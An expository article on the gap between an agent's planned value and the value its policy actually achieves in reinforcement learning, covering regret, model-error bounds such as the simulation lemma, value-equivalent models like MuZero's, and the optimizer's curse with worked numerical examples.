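# Subjective and true value functions in bounded agents: why the value an agent plans on differs from the value its policy achieves

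## The value an agent expects and the value its policy earns

A value function takes any situation a decision-maker can be in and gives the total reward to expect from then on. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, and decision theory and economics use much the same idea. In these fields, an agent is anything that perceives and acts in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. When the agent is a program, words such as "believes" and "expects" refer to numbers that it stores or computes.

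"Value" can mean two different numbers. The subjective value is the agent's own estimate, which depends on what it believes and how much it has thought. The true value is the average total reward that the agent's behaviour would bring, and it depends only on the behaviour and the world. The two would be equal for an agent that knew the world perfectly, could compute everything that follows from its knowledge, and could foresee its own behaviour. For other agents they can differ, sometimes greatly.

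A bounded agent is a decision-maker with limited information, time or computing power. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit the economist Herbert Simon with the objection that economic theory had treated economic actors as perfectly rational, when real ones have limited time and powers of deliberation. They also point out that even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, since a perfectly rational agent maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs, which can be wrong. Unlimited computing power alone therefore does not ensure that an agent's subjective value matches the true value.

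### Rewards, policies and models

In the standard model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with an observation and a reward. The reward is a single number, higher when things go better by the standard of the agent's goal. The record of actions, observations and rewards so far is called the history. In many problems, the latest observation contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. Researchers then call that observation a state and the problem a Markov decision process. In other problems, the whole history must serve as the state.

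Rewards arrive over many steps, so the agent needs a way of adding them up. The usual way is to multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives as r₂ and as 8.1 if it arrives as r₃. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. For a task that is sure to end, one can set γ to 1 and add the rewards.

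A policy is the rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history. Many textbooks use the word more narrowly, for a table that lists an action for each state. A learning agent keeps changing such a table, but the wider definition already covers those changes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) note in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms, each follow a single policy in this wider sense even as their tables change. If an agent discovers on Tuesday that a road is closed and drives another way on Wednesday, both routes belong to the same policy, because the policy specifies what to do whether or not the agent's history includes the closed road.

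Everitt and colleagues also study agents that can rewrite their own code, and they do describe this as a change of policy. The wide definition can also cover this case, because the original program and the history together determine which program is running at any moment. The whole succession of programs is therefore one rule from histories to actions.

The last component is the agent's model, its beliefs about how the environment responds to actions and what rewards it gives. Everitt and colleagues write these beliefs as a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each thing the agent might perceive next. A policy combined with the real environment determines the probability of every possible future. Replacing the real environment with the agent's model gives probabilities that may or may not be close to the real ones. The same policy therefore has two expected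 total rewards, one under the real environment and one under the model.

### Planned, achieved and optimal value

The definitions that matter most come close to those of Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The achieved value (their "true" value) of a policy π after a history h is

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\text{world}}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \mid h \,\right],$$

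where the expectation is the average over everything that could happen when the agent follows π in the real environment. Daswani and Leike stress that this is an objective quantity, which nobody can calculate without knowing the environment. The optimal value, V\*, is the highest achieved value that any policy could have there. The planned value, V̂, is the total future reward that the agent expects, given its present beliefs and the planning it has done.

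Daswani and Leike define an agent as a policy together with a value estimator. The definition does not require the estimate to match the value the policy earns. The estimate may come from a model, in which case it is an expectation under the agent's beliefs, or it may be a quick guess. They note that for any estimate, some probability distribution would reproduce it, but calling that distribution the agent's expectation only makes sense if the agent really learns a model.

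The notation in this literature is easy to misread. Everitt and colleagues write V^π for an expectation under the agent's own beliefs, so their "optimal" policy is the one that looks best to the agent. In what follows, however, V^π and V\* always refer to the real environment.

Achieved value depends on everything the agent will really do, including changing its mind, lapsing, learning and replanning, and on how long it spends deciding. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of decision time with a machine that sorts letters. Each of its decision procedures has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward of the action it recommends if the machine carries it out at once. Suppose a procedure has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds, and the next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. The procedure finishes before the letter arrives in only three cases out of ten,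 so by their formula a machine that runs it alone earns 0.21. A cruder procedure with quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds earns 0.25. A machine that expected to earn 0.7 from the first procedure would be ignoring the time it takes to decide.

The value a policy achieves is an average over chance outcomes, so an unlucky outcome doesn't mean the agent's estimate was wrong. If a ticket pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, an agent that values it at 6 has valued it correctly even if it pays nothing. For a single reward, Daswani and Leike split the difference between the reward received and the reward the agent expected into luck (the reward received minus its true average) and what they call pessimism (the true average minus the agent's expectation), which is the only part that reflects a mistake.

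A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an agent's estimates, and testing them takes many cases. The estimates are calibrated if, whenever the agent gives the same estimate to a group of cases, the average outcome in that group equals the estimate. A calibrated agent can still be wrong in every case. For example, if half the jobs are worth 4 and half are worth 8, an agent that estimates every job at 6 is perfectly calibrated, but each estimate is off by 2.

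The agent itself never sees V^π. From one step to the next it can see something humbler, the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat{V}(h') - \hat{V}(h),$$

that is, the reward received, plus the discounted new estimate, minus the old estimate. Daswani and Leike illustrate it with an air passenger who gets a free drink just before the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The reward is slightly positive, the new estimate of the future is dreadful, and the error is strongly negative. (They propose this quantity as a definition of happiness for learning agents, hence the title of their paper.) If the agent's estimates equal the achieved values of the policy that it follows, they prove, the temporal-difference error averages zero after every history.

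### The value gap and regret

The value gap is planned value minus achieved value, V̂ − V^π. It is positive when the agent expects too much and negative when it expects too little. Regret is optimal value minus achieved value, V\* − V^π. It measures how much the agent loses by not acting optimally, so it is never negative. Either can occur without the other, but they are easily confused because an agent that earns less than it expected has often also chosen badly.

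Daswani and Leike give a two-state example in which the value an agent expects can differ from the value its policy earns. In the starting state, one action leaves the agent where it is and gives a reward of 0. The other gives a reward of −1 and moves the agent to a second state, where it can receive a reward of 2 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the second state is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. Moving is therefore worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and staying forever is worth 0.

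The first example is a pessimistic agent, which initially estimates the value of staying at 0 and the value of moving at slightly less than 0. It stays unless something forces it to explore. Because it expects 0 and gets 0, its value gap is zero, as is its temporal-difference error at every step. Its regret is 1, but it can't detect this from its experience of staying.

An agent can learn the optimal value of the starting state, 1, and still stay put. This can happen in off-policy learning, where an algorithm learns about the best policy while following another. The agent's estimate is correct for the optimal policy, but its own policy earns 0, so its gap and regret are both 1. As long as it neither moves nor lowers the estimate, each step produces a temporal-difference error of 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5.

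An agent that learns its model from data can also predict its results exactly and still do poorly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes an agent that chooses once between a safe action and an untried one. The safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the model assigns it exactly that probability. The untried action gives a reward of 1 with probability 9/10, but the model puts the probability at 1/10. The data came from a policy that always took the safe action, so the model fits them perfectly. The agent therefore takes the safe action, expecting a reward of 0.5. It earns 0.5 on average, which is 0.4 less than it would have earned from the untried action.

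Accurate estimates for every policy, including the ones the agent rejects, would rule out such a loss. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, state the result for an agent that always picks the policy with the highest estimate. If its estimates are within ε of the truth for all policies, its regret, the difference in true value between the best policy and the chosen one, is at most 2ε. The best policy's true value is at most ε above the agent's estimate of it. That estimate is no higher than the estimate for the chosen policy, because the agent picks the policy with the highest estimate. The chosen policy's estimate is in turn at most ε above its true value, so the total difference is at most 2ε.

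The factor of 2 cannot be removed. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 2β and 0, while the model assigns β to both. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing the worse action, it expects β and receives 0, so the value gap is β. Its regret is 2β, because regret includes the agent's underestimate of the other action as well as its overestimate of the one it chose.

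Errors in value estimates can also leave regret unchanged. When an agent ranks its options by estimated value, its choices depend only on the order of the estimates. Adding 3 to every estimate increases the agent's value gap by 3 but does not change its behavior or its regret.

With discounting, both values depend on the time step from which they are measured. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that can rewrite itself and whose choices, measured from the start, fall short of the best by at most ε. A loss at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1) when measured from the start, so by that step the expected loss can have grown to as much as ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the maximum possible loss. With γ = 0.9, this is about ten times ε after 22 steps. An agent can therefore be close to optimal when measured from the start and still do very badly later. This growth depends on imperfect optimisation. For agents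 that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge, the ability to rewrite themselves does not increase the worst-case loss.

Optimal value is also a demanding standard. Russell and Subramanian argue that no program on an ordinary computer could maximise its expected points against grandmasters in tournament chess. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move in principle, but it would run out of time and lose. Under their alternative standard, bounded optimality, an agent needs only the best program that its machine can run. Such an agent may still have regret relative to V\*, because V\* also covers policies that no program on that machine could carry out.

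### A worked example with two jobs

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe job, which pays 5 for certain, and an ambitious one. If the agent finishes the ambitious job, it gets 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. If it quits midway, it gets 2. There is no discounting, and the agent knows what the safe job pays.

The agent believes that the ambitious job succeeds with probability 0.8, and it plans to finish. It has not calculated the job's expected value, but its rough estimate is 9. Since 9 is more than 5, it takes the job. It does not foresee that it will quit half the time, for reasons unrelated to how the job is going.

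| Quantity | Where it comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value, V̂ | the agent's rough estimate | 9 |
| What the agent's model implies for the plan | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| What the plan is worth in the real world | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Achieved value, V^π | half the time 6, half the time 2 | 4 |
| Optimal value, V\* | take the ambitious job and finish it | 6 |

The value gap is 9 − 4 = 5 and the regret is 6 − 4 = 2. The gap exceeds the regret by 3 because the agent expects 9, while the optimal value, the highest average any policy could earn, is 6.

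The agent would do best by finishing the ambitious job, but given how it will actually behave, it would earn 5 from the safe job and only 4 from the ambitious one. It is contested whether an option should be valued by the agent's ideal or actual follow-through, and the definitions of gap and regret do not settle this.

### Splitting the gap into its sources

The rows of the table between planned and achieved value suggest how to take the gap apart. Every plan consists of a first step and an assumed continuation, the later choices that the plan takes for granted when it values the first step. In the example the first step is to accept the ambitious job, and the assumed continuation is to finish it. Write p for the policy that does exactly what the plan says, V_m^p for the value that the agent's model implies for p, and V^p for the value of p in the real environment. Then

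$$\hat{V} - V^{\pi} = \underbrace{(\hat{V} - V_m^{p})}_{\text{evaluation error}} + \underbrace{(V_m^{p} - V^{p})}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(V^{p} - V^{\pi})}_{\text{misprediction of own conduct}}$$

The equation holds because V_m^p and V^p each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In the example, the terms are 9 − 8 = 1, 8 − 6 = 2 and 6 − 4 = 2, which add up to 5.

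The identity is just arithmetic, so it holds for any agent whose beliefs and plans can be specified. It is useful because each term has a different remedy. Evaluation error is a failure to work out what follows from beliefs the agent already has, so more thinking would remove it without any new information. Removing model error requires information about the world. Misprediction of its own conduct would remain even if the agent knew the job's true odds and calculated correctly, because it would still lack a fact about itself. With these beliefs and unlimited time to think, an agent would lower its estimate from 9 to 8 and still be off by 4.

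Suwandi also adds and subtracts intermediate values, but does so to bound the loss from planning with a learned model. This loss is the difference in value between the best policy and the chosen one, both judged by an ideal model. It is at most the size of the learned model's error about the best policy, plus the size of its error about the chosen policy, plus whatever the planner loses by failing to maximise within the learned model. The bound has to include the error about the best policy, even though the agent may never follow that policy. The identity for the value gap has no such term, so it gives no information about missed opportunities.

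Each term can be negative. If the agent's rough estimate had been 7, the evaluation error would have been −1. If the agent had believed the success rate was 0.5, the model error would also have been −1.

The term for mispredicting one's own conduct can also be negative, when the agent does better than its plan. Suppose the agent can see midway whether the job will fail and quits exactly when it will, although it didn't consider this when it made the plan. It earns 10 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, or 6.8 on average. The plan to finish regardless is still worth 6, so the term is 6 − 6.8 = −0.8, and the gap is 1 + 2 − 0.8 = 2.2. No other policy does better than 6.8, so the agent has zero regret even though it expects too much. A definition that tied achieved value to the original plan would leave out the improvement, which comes entirely from replanning.

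The identity corrects the agent's beliefs about the world first and its beliefs about its own conduct second, but this order is a convention. We could instead start by asking what the agent's model would imply if the agent knew its own habits. In the original example, where the agent quits half the time for unrelated reasons, the model would then give half of 8 plus half of 2, which is 5. Misprediction of conduct now accounts for 8 − 5 = 3 and model error for 5 − 4 = 1. The total is unchanged, but one unit has moved from model error to misprediction of conduct because the two mistakes interact. Overrating the odds of success matters only when the agent finishes, and it finishes only half the time. Any claim that one source of error is larger than the other therefore depends on the order of correction.

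The figures 8 and 5 in this calculation correspond to a distinction that Everitt and colleagues draw for agents that can modify themselves. An "ignorant" value function assumes that the agent's current policy will keep choosing its actions. A "realistic" one uses the policy that will actually choose them at each later step. Both take their probabilities from the agent's beliefs, so a realistic agent can still be badly wrong about the world. In the job example, a realistic agent would value the ambitious and safe jobs equally.

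Picking the option with the highest estimate biases the error in the chosen estimate upward. For example, the ambitious job will earn this agent 4, but the agent takes it only if its estimate is above the safe job's 5. So whenever it takes the ambitious job, it has overestimated the job's value by more than 1.

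## Wrong beliefs about the world

The effect of model error alone is the difference between a fixed policy's value under the agent's model, V_m^π, and its value in the real environment, V^π. In the example of the two jobs, the agent had only one number wrong, the chance of success, which it put at 0.8 instead of 0.6. In a longer task, the agent relies on its model at every step, and if it mispredicts where one action leads, it also predicts the next step from the wrong starting point. Small errors at each step can therefore produce a large error in the policy's estimated total value.

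### The simulation lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives algorithms that learn to act almost optimally in an unknown environment within a reasonable number of steps. An agent using them builds its model from limited experience, and a result in the paper, now known as the simulation lemma, shows how accurate that model must be before the agent can safely plan with it.

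The usual modern version assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two numbers measure the model's error:

- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward from any state.
- ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of what comes next. For a given state, take the difference between the model's probability and the real one for each possible next state, ignore the signs, and add up the differences.

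For the ambitious job, the model's probabilities of success and failure are each off by 0.2, which adds up to 0.4. Half of that sum, 0.2, is the amount of probability the model misplaces.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as follows, for every state s and every policy π:

$$\left|V_m^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

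The proof follows the error through a single step. Let E be the largest value error in any state. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The model can get the reward wrong by ε_R. It can also put up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the average next value by at most (ε_T/2)/(1 − γ). Finally, the model's value for the next state can itself be wrong by up to E. With discounting, this gives

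$$E \;\le\; \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma E.$$

Moving γE to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, and Kearns and Singh call it the horizon time. The reward term contains this factor once, and the transition term contains it squared. A wrong reward adds an error of at most ε_R at each step, while a wrong transition can lose all the reward that would have followed, and the model can make such an error at every step. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that transition errors are much more serious than reward errors, and gives this quadratic growth as the reason some algorithms simulate fewer than 10 steps at a time.

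The same pattern holds without discounting. For a task of H steps, Lobel and Parr give the older bound as ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4. With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.1, the bound is 2.25 for 10 steps and 9.5 for 20, so doubling the task's length more than quadruples it.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two errors at each step. Response error comes from predicting the wrong reward in the states the policy actually reaches. State-displacement error comes from predicting the wrong states, and this is the error that can build up across steps.

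### The tight bound

Suppose the model gets every reward right but misplaces 5% of the probability at each step, so ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the simulation lemma bounds the value error at 4.5, when the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 495, which is larger than any possible error because no value can be more than 100.

Lobel and Parr trace this to the way the proof adds up errors. The proof allows for the model misplacing another 5% of the probability at every step, without capping the total at 100%. The total would reach 100% after 20 steps and an impossible 200% after 40.

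They instead track how much the model still gets right, measured by the overlap between the real and predicted distributions over states after some number of steps. To compute the overlap, they take the smaller of the real and predicted probabilities for each state and add these up. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. After one step it is at least 1 − ε_T/2, or 0.95 in the example. Each further step preserves at least 95% of the remaining overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least 0.95^t. After 20 steps at least about 36% remains, and the overlap never falls below zero.

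The rest follows from assuming the worst about everything outside the overlap. There, the policy might earn 1 in the real environment and 0 in the model, or the reverse. Inside the overlap the rewards differ by at most ε_R. The error in the expected reward after t steps is therefore at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon_R)\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon_T}{2}\right)^{t}.$$

Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps, starting from t = 0, gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

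$$\left|V_m^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

For ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

The two bounds nearly agree when the horizon is short. Lobel and Parr show that the old bound is the best linear approximation to theirs when the model's errors are close to zero, and that it becomes too pessimistic as the errors or the horizon grow. Even under their bound, a model that is 95% right at every step can get the value wrong by 83% of the maximum when γ = 0.99.

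A two-state example shows that this can happen. Suppose a machine is either working or broken. In the real environment, the working machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks. In the model, it breaks for good with probability 0.05 at each step and earns nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the real value is 10 and the model's value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The difference, about 3.1, equals the bound. As Lobel and Parr point out, the breakdowns in the model have the same effect as a lower discount factor, here 0.855 instead of 0.9.

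The agent in this example expects too little, but an agent can also expect too much. If the breakdowns are real and the model leaves them out, the agent expects 10 and earns 6.9. At γ = 0.99, it expects 100 and earns about 17. The gap is smaller in most environments, because a wrong prediction rarely leads to the loss of all future reward.

Both bounds compare probabilities state by state, which works badly when states vary continuously. Suppose a robot arm moves in a perfectly predictable way and the model is always one millimetre off. The model then puts all its probability on the wrong state, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, and even the tight bound allows the loss of every reward after the first. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures the error as a distance instead. For deterministic environments, it bounds the value error by

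$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

Here ε_rew is the largest error in the learned reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted next state and the real one. The constants L_r, L_f and L_π limit how fast the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change as their inputs change. Each step multiplies any existing gap between the imagined and real states by at most L_f(1 + L_π). If that factor and L_r(1 + L_π) are both 1, then at γ = 0.9 an ε_dyn of 0.001 changes the value by at most 0.09. The result requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, so it gives no guarantee in environments where small differences grow quickly.

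### From value error to regret

An agent usually wants a model so that it can choose a policy, but the policy that is best in the model may not be best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the factor of 2 that Tětek and colleagues found also applies here. If E is the worst value error, the model's value for the best policy is too low by at most E, and its value for the chosen policy is too high by at most E, so the regret is at most 2E. In the example with γ = 0.9, this bound is 6.2 out of 10.

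Doubling a tight bound on value error doesn't always give a tight bound on regret. With γ = 0.99, for example, the doubled bound is 166, but regret cannot exceed 100.

Regret also depends on how close the options are in value. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states that an agent choosing among several actions still picks the best one if every estimate is within ε of the true value and the best action's true value exceeds the second best's by more than 2ε. The errors can lower the best action's estimate by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε, so the best action's estimate remains the highest.

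Errors can be even larger than this without doing harm. *Active Feature Acquisition with Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must guess a yes-or-no label and has 2 units to spend on clues. It can spend 1 unit to find out which of two further clues reveals the label, then buy that clue with the other unit and always guess correctly. Or it can spend both units on a shortcut that is right three times out of four.

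In the agent's training records, the clue it needs next is missing with probability p, and the agent has to guess when this happens. If it ignores why it guessed, it learns that the two-step plan is right with probability (1 − p) + p/2, or 1 − p/2. When p = 0.4, the learned value is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low but still higher than the shortcut's 0.75, so the agent chooses correctly and has no regret. When p = 0.6, the learned value is 0.7, so the agent takes the shortcut and its accuracy is 0.75 instead of 1.

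The two-step plan is really worth 0.25 more than the shortcut, so the 2ε rule guarantees the right choice only while the error is below 0.125. Here the choice stays right until the error reaches 0.25, because the agent values the shortcut correctly. The rule's limit is lower because it covers cases where the agent also overrates the shortcut.

### Getting only the values right

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to look for improvements in how agents train their models, not in better proofs. (The older bound, which it also uses, is tight only for small errors.) An exact version of the simulation lemma suggests what to aim for. Jamieson, in lectures at the University of Washington, gives it for a model with correct rewards:

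$$Q^{\pi} - Q_m^{\pi} = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P_m^{\pi})^{-1}(P - P_m)V^{\pi}$$

Q^π is the value of taking a given action now and following π afterwards, and Q_m^π is the same quantity in the model. P and P_m are tables of the real and modelled transition probabilities, P_m^π is the modelled table when π chooses the actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (P − P_m)V^π is the model's error about the average value of the next state, for each state and action. The inverse matrix adds up these errors, with discounting, over everything the model predicts will happen later.

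Wrong probabilities therefore cause a value error only if they change the average value of the next state. If a model predicts one state in place of another that is equally valuable under the policy, ε_T can be as large as 2 while the value error is zero. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a standard for models. Many planning methods use a model only to perform Bellman updates. An update starts with a function v that assigns a number to each state, and replaces v(s) with the expected reward from s plus γ times the average of v over the next states:

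$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right],$$

where the policy π chooses the action and s′ is the next state. Repeating the update leads to the value of π. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses nothing else can't tell the two models apart.

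*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such a model can ignore aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task. For example, a route planner needs to know how long each road takes but not what the scenery looks like.

How much a model can leave out depends on the policies and functions for which it must be right. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until it contains at most the true model. With 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, the table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. If the model must be right for two sufficiently different policies and five independent functions, at most 100 of these numbers remain free. With ten independent functions instead of five, none remain free.

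Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a model, chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues show that it can miss a value-equivalent model that the agent could have represented, because it uses some of the model's limited capacity for details that are irrelevant to planning. They compared the two approaches on a four-room maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task. On each task they collected data with random actions, trained the models, planned with them and ran the resulting policies in the real task. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when model capacity was most limited.

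### What MuZero's model gets right

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system built along these lines. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) gives its equations. The program turns what it observes into a hidden state. From a hidden state and an action, its model predicts a reward and the next hidden state, and from each hidden state it predicts a value and likely actions. The model doesn't have to predict the next screen or board. MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible sequences of actions in this model.

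He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the learned model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment.

Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate only over short horizons. The errors started close to zero but grew steadily as He and colleagues extended the horizon to 5 steps in Breakout and 10 in the other tasks. They also checked every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other tasks, and the models' errors were larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

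They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies the agent learned later. This limits how much planning can help, because an agent won't find a better policy by searching more deeply in a model that evaluates that policy inaccurately. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because 5 steps were too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

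A result in Luo and colleagues' survey agrees in direction with what He and colleagues measured. It replaces the worst-case model error with the average error on the agent's data, which is much easier to measure, but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The guarantee is weak because, with rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, a policy divergence of only 0.01 makes this term about 28, when the largest possible value is 10.

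To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues removed the policy prior, the network that steers MuZero's search towards actions its policy favours. They also replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search in a perfect model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored, planning did modestly better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and no better in Breakout.

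Part of the failure may come from the test, which let the search look as many as 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander, far beyond the 10 steps used in training. But in Cart Pole, the sequences that the search explored had smaller value errors with the policy prior than without it, which supports He and colleagues' explanation. The prior keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate, and away from unfamiliar actions whose value the model may exaggerate. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to systems that train their models differently.

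An agent can also predict the score directly, without simulating. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* compares this approach with simulating H steps and then scoring the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error bound for simulation is the scoring error plus H times the error per step, with the simulation part capped at 1. An error of 0.02 per step thus adds 0.4 to the bound over 20 steps. The bound for direct prediction has no simulation term, but it is useful only if the direct predictions are accurate. Luo and colleagues also point out an advantage of simulation, which is that an agent can use a model to evaluate policies it has never followed, whereas a learned value function is tied to the policy that produced its data.

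## Choosing the option with the highest estimate

A wrong model can make the estimated value of a fixed policy too high or too low. When an agent chooses the policy with the highest estimate, that policy may rank first because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it. The chosen policy's estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if the agent's estimates are not too high on average.

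Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that for each option the errors average zero. Let b be the option that is really best, c the option the agent chooses, V an estimate and μ a true value. The agent chooses c because its estimate is the highest, so V_c is at least V_b. Averaging over the possible errors gives

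$$\mathbb{E}[V_c] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_b] = \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_c].$$

On average, the agent's estimate for the option it chooses is at least the true value of the best option, and the value it gets is at most that. If errors in the estimates can change which option the agent chooses, the average value gap is positive. This effect, the optimizer's curse, explains why evaluation error and model error tend to be positive for the plan an agent adopts. It does not add a fourth term to the split of the value gap.

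*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, by Smith and Winkler, gives an example with three options that are all worth 0. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The paper also gives the average disappointment with 30 options, which is about 2 standard deviations.

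The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the agent chooses a clearly superior option whether or not it has overestimated that option. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had led their 2006 paper to exaggerate how quickly the disappointment shrinks. The table gives their results for three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Spacing between true values | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
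|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

With a spacing of 1, the agent chooses correctly almost three times out of four, but it still overestimates what it will get by more than half a standard deviation.

### Correcting the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes what such options are usually worth. Suppose the three true values, like the three errors, come from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is then the sum of a value and an error that vary equally, and the highest of the three estimates averages about 1.20. On average, half of that is value and half is error, so the chosen option is worth only about 0.60. Combining an estimate with this prior halves it, so the agent's expectation for the option it chooses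 also averages about 0.60.

Halving the estimates removes the value gap but does not change their order, so the agent makes the same choice as before. An agent that knew the true values would get 0.85 on average, so the regret is about 0.25 with or without the correction.

In general, if true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error in an estimate V has standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate for normal distributions is

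$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the mean. The pull is stronger for noisier estimates, so the correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, with m = 0 and τ = 1, a project with an estimate of 1.0 and σ = 0.5 has its estimate multiplied by four fifths, giving 0.8, while one with an estimate of 1.5 and σ = 2 has its estimate multiplied by one fifth, giving 0.3. The correction therefore reverses the ranking of the two projects.

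The correction in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* removes the bias that comes from choosing the highest estimate, provided the prior and the error distribution are right. One reader objected that the corrected estimates should have the same problem as the originals. The original estimates are correct on average for a given true value, but the agent doesn't know the true value when it chooses. The corrected estimates are correct on average given all the estimates the agent has seen. Choosing among them uses no further information, so the corrected estimate for the chosen option is still correct on average.

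A wrong prior brings the bias back. If the agent in the three-option example believes that τ is 2, it keeps four fifths of each estimate, expects 0.96 and gets 0.60. If it believes that τ is 0.5, it keeps one fifth, expects 0.24 and again gets 0.60. It makes the same choice in both cases because the estimates are equally noisy. In the two-project example, a wrong prior can also cause regret. An agent that believes τ is 4 corrects the estimates to 0.98 and 1.2 and takes the second project, which is worth 0.3 on average if the true τ is 1.

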